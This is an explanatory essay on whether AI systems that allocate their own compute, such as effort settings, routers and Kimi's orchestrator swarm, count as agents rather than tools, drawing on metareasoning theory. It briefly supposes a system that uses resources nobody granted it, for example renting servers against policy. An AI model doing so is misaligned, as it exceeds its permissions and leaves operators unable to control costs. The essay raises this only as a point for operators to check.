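# Self-allocated compute and the distinction between AI tools and AI agents

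## What the question asks

Compute is the processing that a program uses. Engineers measure it in elementary operations, hours of processor time or, for language models, tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads and writes. In ordinary software, the code, the input and the operator determine the amount. Some AI systems now determine part of it themselves. The same model may write fifty tokens of working for one question and thirty thousand for another, although nobody specified which question needed more. A few writers treat this as the point at which an AI system stops being a tool and becomes an agent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from token counts alone, and whether it holds depends mostly on what "tool" and "agent" mean.

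A compute budget is the most compute that a system may use on a task, as set by a person or another program. Docker, whose software packages and runs other programs, documents a typical example in its agent software, a field called `thinking_budget`. For Anthropic's models, a developer can enter between 1,024 and 32,768 tokens. For Google's Gemini 2.5, a developer can enter a token count, 0 to turn reasoning off, or −1 ("dynamic", the default) to let the model choose the amount. So even with the same model and task, this one setting can determine whether a person or the model chooses how much reasoning to use.

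An allocation decision is a choice of how much compute to commit to all or part of a task, when the system could have committed more or less. Calling it a "decision" doesn't imply that the system has a mind. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) defends the same functional language against the charge that it treats software as human. The paper's criterion is whether information about a system's own state regulates what the system does next. The model, the software around it, or even its users may do the regulating.

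"Tool" and "agent" are harder to define. In one sense of the word, a tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, traces this sense to GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. An agent selects and carries out actions in pursuit of an objective. That definition is broad enough to arguably include a thermostat, and the field has never agreed on a narrower one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found developers using "agent" for everything from a system that answers one prompt to customer-support software that works through many steps. They propose defining an agent as software that can make plans to suit its situation in an unpredictable environment. Because usage varies so much, calling a system an agent conveys very little unless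 the speaker specifies a definition.

### Using more is not choosing more

A program's compute use can vary widely without any decision by the program. Merge sort, for example, merges single items into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on until one list remains. Sorting n items takes about log₂ n passes of at most n comparisons each, so the total is roughly n log₂ n. A thousand items need ten passes and about 10,000 comparisons, while a million items need twenty passes and about 20 million comparisons. The second job takes about 2,000 times as many comparisons because the list is longer, but the code follows the same fixed procedure.

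The number of comparisons a sorting program makes can depend on the order of its input as well as the size. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it left past any larger ones. It makes 999 comparisons on a thousand items already in order and 499,500 on the same items in reverse. An observer who saw only these counts might well report that the program "puts in more effort on harder lists". The code even has a point where the program either keeps moving an item or stops.

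The program still makes no allocation decision at that point, because it has no real alternative. Stopping early would give a wrong answer, an unsorted list, and continuing to compare after the item has found its place would not improve the result. An allocation decision requires at least two amounts of compute that would both be adequate, though perhaps with different results.

A program can plan a delivery round by swapping stops and keeping any swap that shortens the route. After a second it has a usable route of, say, 214 kilometres. Another second might shorten it to 209, or might bring no improvement. If the program weighs the possible reduction in distance against the extra second of computing, and then stops or continues, it has made an allocation decision. This is true even if a programmer wrote the weighing rule by hand, though that matters a good deal to whether the program or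 the programmer really set the amount of computing.

Current language-model systems make such choices on a larger scale. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a design in which a dedicated controller chooses what to compute next. At every cycle, the controller rewrites a short account of what the run has produced and what remains. If the task is a mathematical proof and the account lists one lemma as unverified, the controller can start several workers in parallel on that lemma alone, but it could also start fewer or assign them to something else.

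The system's options also go beyond thinking for more or less time. The LessWrong post *how should llm agents spend their test time compute* argues that thinking longer, calling an outside tool and asking for human oversight are all parts of one control problem, because they draw on limited resources. If that is right, choosing to spend another ten thousand tokens can also mean choosing not to ask a person, which bears directly on the dispute about tools and agents.

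### What a difference in kind would take

*Intellect* (2020), a reprinted chapter in which the philosopher Mortimer Adler revisits the argument of his 1967 book on humans and other animals, distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as a long runway has more length than a short one. They differ in kind when one has even a single property that the other lacks altogether, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. If some systems make allocation decisions and others don't, the two groups seem to differ in kind by these definitions.

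This test is too easy to pass. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation paper on Adler's book, pointed out that by this test a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Worse, everything has some property that nothing else has, if only its position in space. She suggested restricting which properties count. For AI systems, a sensible restriction is to count only properties that change how people should predict the system, control it or hold someone to account for it.

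Prediction looks like the easiest of these tests for the strong claim to meet, and it is probably the weakest. Anyone with merge sort's code and the length of the list can calculate an upper limit on the number of comparisons before the program runs. The length of a question is almost no help in predicting how many tokens a self-allocating model will use; for that you need to know how the model responds to similar questions. But plenty of ordinary software is just as hard to predict. A program that searches for a solution to a set of logical constraints can finish one puzzle in a second and run all night on another of the same size, and few people would call it an agent for that reason.

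Sorting programs and self-allocating models differ more clearly in how operators can control their use of compute. The operator of a sorting program limits compute by limiting the length of the list. The operator of a self-allocating model can impose a cap, as with any software, but can influence compute use below that cap only indirectly, through instructions, an effort setting, or further training to change the model's behavior.

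Accountability may matter most to anyone who has to approve a system that allocates its own compute. Suppose a model spends a month's budget overnight on one badly worded question. The user asked the question, the operator set a high spending limit, and the developer trained the model to persist. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the concern that responsibility for what AI systems do becomes harder to trace as they gain autonomy. It also treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability, so a very capable model can run on an amount of compute that a person fixed in advance. If self-allocation changes who is responsible for the cost, it does so because somebody decided not to fix that amount.

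If a self-allocating model differs from other software only in degree, it would call for a milder response. An operator whose model is somewhat less predictable and harder to steer needs tighter caps and better logs, and calling the model an "agent" adds nothing to that.

Adler also describes a superficial difference in kind, which is one explained by an underlying difference in degree, and this case fits software rather well. Ice and water behave quite differently, but the difference comes from how fast their molecules move, with a threshold at the melting point. Self-allocation could be similar. A model might allocate a tenth of its own compute, or half, or nearly all of it, and at some point the operator's methods would stop working. A superficial difference can still be important, since a lorry driver needs to know whether a lake is frozen before driving onto it. Adler calls a difference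 in kind radical when no underlying continuum explains it, and he hesitated to name a single sure example below the level of human beings. That standard is too strict to be useful here. The question is whether self-allocation marks a threshold at which the handling of the system has to change.

### The claim and its opposite

*The Self-Allocating Mind* (AbuAlhaol, 2026), an essay written by an AI technical lead for managers who buy AI systems, makes the boldest claim that self-allocated compute separates agents from tools. AbuAlhaol argues that a model that spends the same effort on every question wastes money on the easy ones and fails without warning on the hard ones. Developers have therefore made effort adjustable, but today it is mostly a person who adjusts it. A model that could judge a task's difficulty beforehand and spend accordingly would have "the core control loop that separates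 a tool from an agent". The user would then describe a goal without saying how much work it should take.

Letting someone else decide how much work a job deserves is a real form of delegation, and people do treat a contractor who sets their own hours differently from one who bills a fixed day. But the essay asserts, without arguing for it, that setting its own effort makes a system an agent. The sentence also specifies an agent fit to be trusted with open-ended work, so it may be a claim about which agents are good. AbuAlhaol also writes that until recently every prompt received the same fixed computation, but language models have always used more computation for a long answer than for a short one.

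Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* presents a better-known version of this view. It lists several kinds of "agentiness" that a neural network can have, including choosing how much to compute, which it classes as an action internal to a computation. It argues that the methods by which a system learns to act in the world can also teach it how long to compute, which data to study and where to look, and that systems that make these choices will outperform systems that don't. This claim is more careful than AbuAlhaol's but weaker, because it makes self-allocation one ingredient of agency among many. The essay even calls an adaptive equation solver, which traces how a quantity changes over time and runs repeatedly until its answer is accurate enough, a kind of agent. If that is an agent, then engineers have had agents in their numerical libraries for decades, and calling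 a system an agent no longer helps people decide whether to worry about it.

Developers' use of the word "agent" only partly supports the strong claim. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process, and recommends them for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps will be needed. Open-ended use of compute is therefore close to the core of the definition. But the guide also describes a design in which a model may sort incoming questions and send the easy ones to a small, cheap model and the hard ones to a large one. That design estimates difficulty and commits compute accordingly, which is AbuAlhaol's loop, yet the guide classes it as a "workflow" rather than an agent.

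The opposing claim is that an amount of compute is one more program output. The way language models work makes this plausible. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including one that marks the end of the text, so it stops thinking by the same process that it uses to pick a comma. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design similarly, as a reactive policy (a learned rule that turns what the system observes into what it does) whose computation grows or shrinks with the reasoning it writes out. Developers train the whole system end to end and expect planning to emerge by itself. On this view, no separate component allots compute to the policy.

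Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, offer a principle that can back this up. They separate autonomy, which is running without outside intervention under a fixed rule, from agency, which is the authority to change the rule while running. A system can have all of the first and none of the second. A model whose training has ended, and whose fixed policy happens to produce long answers to hard questions, looks like a case of exactly that. (Looks like, because they also count switching between strategies at runtime as agency, and a model that moves from a quick method to a slow one might qualify.)

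Every action a software agent takes is a program output, including a bank transfer or a deleted file, so "it is only an output" cannot by itself show that a system is a mere tool. A more serious version of the opposing claim is that choosing an amount of compute is not special among a system's outputs, and that if the system is an agent, something else makes it one. Defenders of the strong claim have to explain what is special about this output, and the obvious candidate is that it controls how much further computing the system does.

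Judging a particular system therefore starts with who sets the amount of compute, and then how that decision is made. The next step is to apply the criteria of the AI safety literature: whether a person stands between the system's answer and any action, whether the allocation changes in response to its own consequences, where the system falls on graded scales of agency, and whether managing its own search is enough to make it an agent. The last check is whether the system keeps to its budget.

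## Who sets the amount of compute?

A coding assistant that fixes a bug uses compute in several places. The model writes tokens as it works through the problem, the tests it runs take processor time and memory, and it may start a second model to search the code. Different people or programs can control each of these, so it is usually clearer to ask who sets the amount for each one than for the whole system.

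### Tracing each part

For each part, an evaluator needs to know who or what picks the amount of compute, what information that choice is based on, who sets the cap, and who can stop the work once it has started. These are often different parties. With a hosted language model, the model may choose how long to reason based on the question alone, while the developer sets the cap and the customer can cancel the request.

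Finding out who sets the amount is usually the hardest part, because documentation tends to give the cap but not what happens below it. It can help to change one element, hold the rest fixed, and see whether compute use changes. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for a different purpose, running software tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two different models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, sub-agents (further model instances that work on part of a task) took up 17.3% of the time spent on tools. With GLM-4.7-Flash, commands run on the local machine took up 98.8% of that time. The surrounding software was the same, so the choice of where to spend compute must have come largely from the models.

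You learn less about who sets the amount of compute by repeating a request. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. The amount of compute therefore isn't fixed, but language models pick their tokens partly at random, so the variation may be due to chance rather than choice.

The cap and the power to stop the agent are easier to trace. On Linux, an operator can put an agent's processes in a group, set a memory limit at which the operating system kills them, and freeze or kill the whole group at any time. But a memory limit can waste memory or destroy work. In the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues measured, memory use averaged 264 megabytes and briefly peaked at 4,060. A cap at the peak leaves most of the memory idle, while a cap near the average kills the job and loses the model's progress. Zheng and colleagues propose that the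 agent declare how much it needs and the operating system enforce the limits, so the operator would still set the cap but the model would make the estimate.

A memory cap also doesn't limit token use, so the container and the model need separate caps. Haiku ran on a remote service, and the local container could have stayed well within its limits while the bill for the model kept growing.

### Six degrees of control

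The answers fall into a rough order. The six degrees below are a working arrangement for this purpose, not an established scale:

1. The amount follows from the code and the input, as with merge sort.
2. A person sets a dial, such as a token limit or an effort level.
3. A hand-written rule sets the amount while the program runs.
4. A learned policy sets the amount, under a cap.
5. The system commits further resources, such as more model instances or rented machines, under delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to commit resources without asking each time.
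6. The system uses resources that nobody granted it.

The six degrees don't quite form a single scale, because the first four concern what picks the amount, while the last two also concern permission. A crude script that has learned nothing could reach degree 6 by renting servers against company policy. Starting a server with the same software might be degree 5 in one company and degree 6 in another.

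The order is still useful because it shows what an operator would have to change to get a different amount of compute. The operator would change the input at degree 1, the dial at degree 2, and the rule at degree 3. With a learned policy, the operator can adjust the cap or use the indirect means already described. With delegated authority, the operator can narrow the permission. At degree 6, the operator may not know that anything needs changing, and the check on whether a system keeps to its budget covers such cases.

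### Two rules written by hand

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. It has an autoscaler that adds copies of a program when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the formula:

desired copies = ⌈current copies × current load ÷ target load⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Load can be processor use, as a percentage of the amount requested for each copy. Suppose a website runs on 4 copies at 90% load and an engineer has set a target of 60%. The formula gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6 copies. If the traffic stays the same and spreads evenly, each copy then runs at 60%.

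By default, the autoscaler repeats this calculation every 15 seconds and makes no change when the load is within 10% of the target, so a load of 64% wouldn't change the number of copies. When it scales down, it uses the highest recommendation from the previous five minutes, so that it doesn't respond to a short lull by removing copies the site will soon need again. The engineer sets a minimum and maximum number of copies, and can also switch the autoscaler off. With a maximum of 5, the site would get 5 copies running at 72%.

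The engineer chose the 60% target, visitors produced the 90% load, and the developers of Kubernetes wrote the formula that turned these into six copies, so nobody chose six directly. The engineer is still the person to ask if six is too many, because raising the target to 75% would give five. Five copies would also have kept the site running, with less room to spare, so the autoscaler is allocating compute in the full sense, though few people would call it an agent.

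A chess engine has to divide its remaining time among its remaining moves. If it has 600 seconds and expects about 40 more moves, a simple rule gives it 600 ÷ 40 = 15 seconds for the next one. The engine searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and has a best move at the end of each round. If the best move stays the same from round to round, more searching probably won't change it, so the engine plays it. If the best move keeps changing, the rule can allow the engine another 15 seconds. That would leave 570 seconds for 39 moves, or about 14.6 seconds each, so the extra search shortens the time for each later move by roughly 0.4 seconds.

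The chess engine's clock rule looks more like thought than the autoscaler does, because the engine sets the amount of compute from the state of its own search, while the autoscaler measures demand from outside. But a programmer wrote the division and the test for an unsettled search, the tournament sets the cap, and the operator can stop the engine at any time. Someone might reasonably call a chess engine an agent because it selects moves to win. The clock rule adds little to that case. If such a rule made a program an agent, autoscalers and equation solvers would be agents too.

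Some systems let the operator choose whether a rule of this kind or a language model makes the decision. Sochat and Milroy built software that finds a computer cluster for a scientific job (*Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science*, 2026). The user describes the job in ordinary language, and an AI agent at each cluster reports whether the cluster can run it now, later or not at all. The user's software then selects a cluster, either by applying a fixed rule, such as the lowest cost or the earliest start, or by asking a language model. The agent at the selected cluster writes and submits the job, which commits machine time under delegated authority.

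In simulations, the language model's selections cost about as much as those of the conventional rules, so a lab would struggle to tell a hand-written rule from a learned policy by looking only at its bills. The lab would notice the difference when it wanted to change the selection, because an engineer can read and edit a hand-written lowest-cost rule.

### Effort settings, thinking length and routers

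The effort setting on OpenAI's workspace agents ranges from none to extra high, according to AbuAlhaol. Testers use such settings too. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports results for Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark "at maximum reasoning effort".

A level such as "high" changes how long the model tends to work but doesn't set a number of tokens. The model still determines how much compute it uses on a particular question, so the same product can be at degree 2 and degree 4 at the same time.

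Figures from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, show how much a cap can leave open. Its launch post for an earlier model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, gives a limit of 96,000 tokens per answer on several tests. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the average number of tokens that the model produced:

| Test | Average tokens | Share of the 96,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 14,000 | 15% |
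| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25,000 | 26% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 36,000 | 38% |

The testers set the limit of 96,000 tokens, and the model's learned policy determined how many tokens each answer used. Some answers may have reached the limit without the average showing it, but on a typical question the limit had very little effect. Moonshot influenced the policy during training, partly by rewarding the model for solving problems within a token budget, but nobody at the company chose the amounts themselves. An operator who wanted shorter answers could lower the limit, but a limit of 20,000 tokens would cut off the average olympiad answer before it was finished.

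Model routers, like the question-sorting design in Anthropic's guide, choose which model or mode handles a request. When Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, users of Moonshot's app chose among Instant, Thinking, Agent and Agent Swarm modes. According to Moonshot AI's later help page, *Agent Swarm*, the user still selects the swarm for the first task, but in later turns the software switches automatically between ordinary chat and the agent, depending on the task. The page doesn't explain whether a hand-written rule or a trained model does the switching, so a customer can't tell whether the router belongs at degree 3 or degree 4, only that Moonshot now controls a setting the customer used to choose.

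### An orchestrator in detail

An orchestrator is a model that splits a task and starts other model instances to work on the parts. In the definition that *SwarmBench* (2026) uses, the orchestrator can create a new sub-agent at each step, so the set of sub-agents is not fixed before the run begins. The orchestrator also specifies each new sub-agent's configuration, which can include a role, a model and tools.

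Many products now let a model delegate work to sub-agents, but developers have published little about how they train models to do it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys industrial systems and finds only one, Kimi K2.5, whose developer discloses training the delegating model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The survey counts Claude Code's sub-agents as evidence that the product offers delegation, but not that Anthropic trained a model to delegate.

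Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents. Its orchestrator has one tool for creating a sub-agent with a name and written instructions, and another for giving it a task. While training the orchestrator, Moonshot kept the sub-agents' policies fixed. If it had trained them all together, a wrong final answer could have come from bad delegation or from a sub-agent's bad work, with no good way to tell which to correct.

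*Kimi K2.5* gives the reward as a sum of three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance part measures how well the system completed the whole task. The parallel part rewards starting sub-agents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself and never learns whether delegating would help. On its own, that reward would encourage the orchestrator to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the finish part rewards sub-agents for completing what they were given. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the parallel and finish parts. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on performance.

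When the system is in use, the orchestrator decides whether to start a sub-agent, but Moonshot shaped that decision through training. It first rewarded the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and also trained it on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. Moonshot never instructed the model to work in parallel in the training prompts, but it designed the tasks so that working in parallel would work better.

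The way Moonshot counted steps matters for cost. It limited what it called critical steps, where a step is roughly one action, such as a web search:

critical steps = Σₜ (main stepsₜ + longest sub-agentₜ)

For each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent and leaves out the other sub-agents' steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps, although the system takes 63 in total. Splitting the 40-step job evenly between two sub-agents would cut the critical steps to 21 and leave the total at 63. With a hundred sub-agents taking 12 steps each, the stage would have 13 critical steps and a total of 1,201.

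So this measure rewards finishing sooner and barely penalizes total compute, though Moonshot rewarded using fewer tokens elsewhere in training. The results are consistent with an emphasis on speed. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot also warns on its help page that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

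How much the extra compute helps depends on what the swarm is compared with. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Moonshot reports 78.4% for the swarm and 60.6% for a single agent. But a single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot, which developed the swarm, ran all of these tests itself.

Moonshot capped the number of steps in its tests. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent 100. On WideSearch, the orchestrator and each sub-agent could take 100, and on an in-house test, the orchestrator could take 100 and each sub-agent 50. Capping each sub-agent limits the total number of steps only weakly, because the orchestrator decides how many sub-agents there are. A hundred sub-agents with 100 steps each could take 10,000 steps, far more than the 1,500 in Moonshot's launch post.

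It is also unclear whether 1,500 tool calls is a cap. Moonshot AI wrote "up to 1,500" in the launch post but "over 1,500" in a second announcement, *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. Kimi K3 now runs the swarm, and Moonshot has raised the figures to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, but its help page uses both "up to" and "over" for the number of steps. Anyone approving a budget needs to know whether that number is a cap.

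The user still decides whether to start a swarm, chooses the paid plan, and can watch the sub-agents work live. The help page mentions no setting for how many sub-agents to start. The second announcement promised "dynamic control of parallel width" later, but didn't explain whether the user or the model would have that control.

### An audit of one request

*Kimi K2.5* includes an abridged record of one request to the swarm. A user supplied 32 videos of a computer game, about 24 hours and 40 gigabytes in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player went up a level. The compute use traces back like this:

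| Part of the work | Amount | What picked it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm or single agent | Swarm | A person, by selecting the mode | 2 |
| Sub-agents to analyse the videos | 32 | A written rule on large files, the number of files, and the orchestrator | 3 and 5 |
| Still images from the first video | 82 | The sub-agent | 4 |
| Sub-agents to cut short clips | 9 | The orchestrator | 5 |
| Processing for one clip | 10 seconds of video | Ordinary video software, following the orchestrator's command | 1 |

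Much of the decision to use 32 sub-agents seems to have come from a file of standing instructions that the orchestrator had access to. In its written working, it cited a rule from that file to use sub-agents in parallel for videos of 25 megabytes or more, and every video was over that size. The orchestrator could have given each sub-agent two videos or four, so one per video seems to have been its own choice. A model's written working doesn't prove what caused its behavior. The way to check the rule's effect would be to delete it and run the request again.

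The sub-agent that took 82 images from the first video had more freedom. The published record contains no instruction to take 82, and 40 or 200 might have worked as well. Examining each image takes compute, so this small choice, made separately for each of 32 videos, could easily have affected the total compute more than the number of sub-agents did.

The nine later sub-agents are the clearest case of delegated authority. The orchestrator read the finished analyses, picked out exciting moments and started new sub-agents to cut the clips, this time without citing a rule in its reasoning. These sub-agents may not have been worth starting. In the one example the record shows, the orchestrator had already written the full command for the video software and could have run it itself, but it started another model to do so. This is roughly what one would expect after training that counted only the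 slowest sub-agent.

The record shows no sign of degree 6. The files came from the folder the user named, and the results went where the user asked. To reduce the bill, the system's owner could most easily cut the 32 sub-agents by editing the rule about large files. There is no such rule to edit for the other nine, but the owner could ask the orchestrator to create fewer sub-agents, cap their number, or remove the tool that creates them.

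## How does a program decide how long to compute?

The chess engine's clock rule gives an unsettled search another 15 seconds without estimating what those seconds are worth. The theory of metareasoning, which deals with choosing computations and deciding when to stop, provides a way to estimate this. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard form of the theory around 1990. They treated a computation like any other action, since it takes time, the program can choose whether to perform it, and some choices are better than others.

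*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the basic idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve the resulting decision. Good wanted to use this method to control search in chess.

### What a computation is worth

A computation is useful only if it leads the program to a better action, so Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus whatever is lost by computing. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, gives the resulting rule. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest value until every remaining computation has a negative value, and then takes the action that looks best.

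Suppose a program must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 13 or 5. B is worth 9 on average, so a program that stops now takes A and gets 10. If the program first runs a simulation that reveals B's actual value, it takes B when B is worth 13 and A when B is worth 5. Its average result is then (13 + 10) ÷ 2 = 11.5.

The simulation therefore raises the expected result by 1.5, so the program should run it only if the penalty for computing is less than 1.5. If the penalty is 1, the simulation's net value is 0.5 and the program should run it; if the penalty is 2, the net value is −0.5 and the program should take A immediately.

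All of the gain comes from cases where the simulation changes the choice. If A were worth 14, learning about B would be worth nothing, because even B's good outcome wouldn't beat A. Difficulty is therefore the wrong basis for allocating compute, which is a problem for AbuAlhaol's picture of a model that sets its compute by how difficult it judges a task to be. An extremely hard question can warrant almost no compute, either because the model won't solve it anyway or because the answer wouldn't change what anybody does.

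### The decision in symbols

Most real problems offer many possible computations, and the result of one affects whether the next is worthwhile. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to each city, but there isn't time to run them all. Callaway and colleagues describe such a problem as a meta-level decision process, which has four parts:

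| Part | Meaning | In the example of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| b | A belief state, meaning the probabilities the program currently assigns | A is worth 10; B is worth 13 or 5, with equal chance |
| c, or ⊥ | Run a computation, or stop and act | Simulate B, or stop |
| T(b, c, b′) | The probability that computation c changes belief b into belief b′ | ½ that B turns out to be worth 13, ½ that it turns out to be worth 5 |
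| r | The reward: −cost(c) for computing, or the expected worth of the best option for stopping | −1 for simulating, 10 for stopping now |

With these numbers, simulating first and then choosing gives −1 + ½ × 13 + ½ × 10 = 10.5, against 10 for stopping. In general:

VOC(c, b) = expected worth of the eventual choice − worth of the best choice now − expected cost of computing

The first and last terms cover c and any computations worth running after it. Stopping has a value of zero, so the program stops when no computation has a value above zero.

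This scheme can include a compute budget if the designer adds the amount already used to the state, as Hay and colleagues point out. The program could then run another simulation early in the budget but stop near the end, even if its belief is the same at both points.

Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an ideal program computes on average, when every computation has the same cost:

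average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ cost of one computation

For A and B, perfect information is worth 1.5. If the program could learn about B only through small simulations that each lowered utility by 0.1, it should run at most 15 on average.

A single run can use far more computation than the average run. In one of their examples, a program chooses between an option known to succeed half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. If it simulates the second option and sees a success followed by a failure, the two cancel out and the program is left with the belief it started with. So if simulating was worthwhile before, it is worthwhile again. This can happen any number of times, although long runs are increasingly unlikely. An operator therefore can't conclude from one enormous bill that the stopping rule is bad. The average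 over many tasks is better evidence.

### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Suppose simulating B reduces the program's payoff by 1, so that the simulation's value is 0.5, but working that out reduces the payoff by another 0.6. The program ends up with 10.5 − 0.6 = 9.9, which is less than if it had taken A immediately. It could first estimate whether the calculation was worth doing, but that estimate would reduce the payoff too.

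Philosophers call this the regress problem. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) introduces it with the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount, or first choose a method for picking one, or first deliberate about which method to choose, and so on. With each added level, the description of her problem seems more complete but less like a problem people actually face.

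Higher levels of metareasoning also tend to be harder. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) concludes that a program with perfect metareasoning would often do worse than one with none, because it would use more computation to find the same answer, but that a program with limited metareasoning can do better than either.

A program can use a one-step estimate to limit the computation it spends deciding how long to compute. It assumes that the next computation will be its last, so it has to consider only that computation's possible results. The program applies this rule without deliberating about whether to use it, so the regress of deliberating about deliberation stops at the first level.

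The estimate is too low when computations are useful only in combination. Suppose A is worth 10 again, and B is worth 16 if it passes two checks and 0 otherwise. B has an even chance of passing each check, and each check the program runs reduces the final result by 0.5. If B passes the first check, it is worth 8 on average, which is still less than A. The first check alone can't change the choice, so its value under the one-step rule is −0.5, and the program stops and takes A for 10. A program that looked two steps ahead would run the first check, and the second only if B passed the first. It would choose B a quarter of the time and A otherwise, for an average of 11.5. The checks would subtract 0.75 on average, leaving 10.75.

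Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule computes, the ideal program would compute too, so the rule may stop too early but never continues too long.

A program can also learn a better estimate from experience. Callaway and colleagues tested this on a task in which the program predicts one of two outcomes, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It can first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a deduction from its score for each. Their method learned how much weight to give the one-step estimate, the value of perfect information and the deduction. It scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy, which was known for these small problems. Where more than one piece of evidence was worth gathering, it beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average.

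Bounded optimality deals with the regress differently, by changing what the designer optimizes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose looking for the best program for a given machine and set of tasks, instead of the best computation at each moment. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write this as:

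P_opt = argmax V(f(P, M), E, U), over all programs P that can run on machine M

Here f(P, M) is the behavior that program P produces on machine M, E is the environment, U is the performance measure, and V is the expected score. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a best program always exists, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, and one or more of them must have the highest expected score.

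Suppose a machine faces the original choice between A and B many times, and simulating B costs 0.5 on half the occasions and 2.5 on the other half. Three programs could run on it:

| Program | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never simulates | 10 |
| Always simulates | 11.5 − 1.5 = 10 |
| Spends 0.2 finding out the cost, then simulates only if it is low | ½ × 11 + ½ × 10 − 0.2 = 10.3 |

The third program is best. If finding out the cost took 0.6 instead of 0.2, its average would fall to 9.9 and it would be the worst. Ranking the programs doesn't require a further level of deliberation, because each score already accounts for metareasoning.

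Bounded optimality moves the work of finding the best program from the running program to its designer or a training process, which searches in advance using separate compute. The resulting program may be best only for the tasks the designer had in mind. It might also allocate compute very well without calculating value, by following a rule that happened to score highest in the search.

Thorstad objects to a related idea, that an action is rational whenever a rational way of deliberating produced it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Leaving quick reasoning unchecked may be a sensible policy overall, since checking everything takes a lot of effort, but the quick reasoning in this case was still bad. It is similarly useful to judge an AI system's answer separately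 from its policy for when to stop computing, since a wrong answer after 50 tokens doesn't by itself show that the policy was bad.

### Learned halting in 2016

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) showed how a neural network could learn when to stop computing. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state after each. Before this paper, the experimenter generally set the number of updates per item. Graves added a halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after every update. The network adds up these numbers and moves on to the next item when the total reaches 0.99.

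If the halting unit produces 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after the third update. Graves treats the numbers as the probabilities of halting at each update and cuts the last one to 0.2 so that they add up to 1. The network's output is the average of its three intermediate outputs, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

Left to itself, such a network computes for as long as it can, since more updates help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a cost to the quantity that training minimizes:

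total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost for each item is the number of updates plus the final weight, or 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 in the example. The multiplier τ sets how heavily the network is penalized for computing. Graves chose it by hand and found the network's behavior quite sensitive to it. He also set a cap of 100 updates per item, but the trained networks used far fewer.

In one test, the network received 64 numbers, each 0, 1 or −1, and had to determine whether the number of ones was odd. Without adaptive computation, a small network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With adaptive computation and τ at 0.03 or below, average error fell under 5%. On ordinary text, the network used more updates at the spaces between words and the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict, but its predictions didn't improve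 much.

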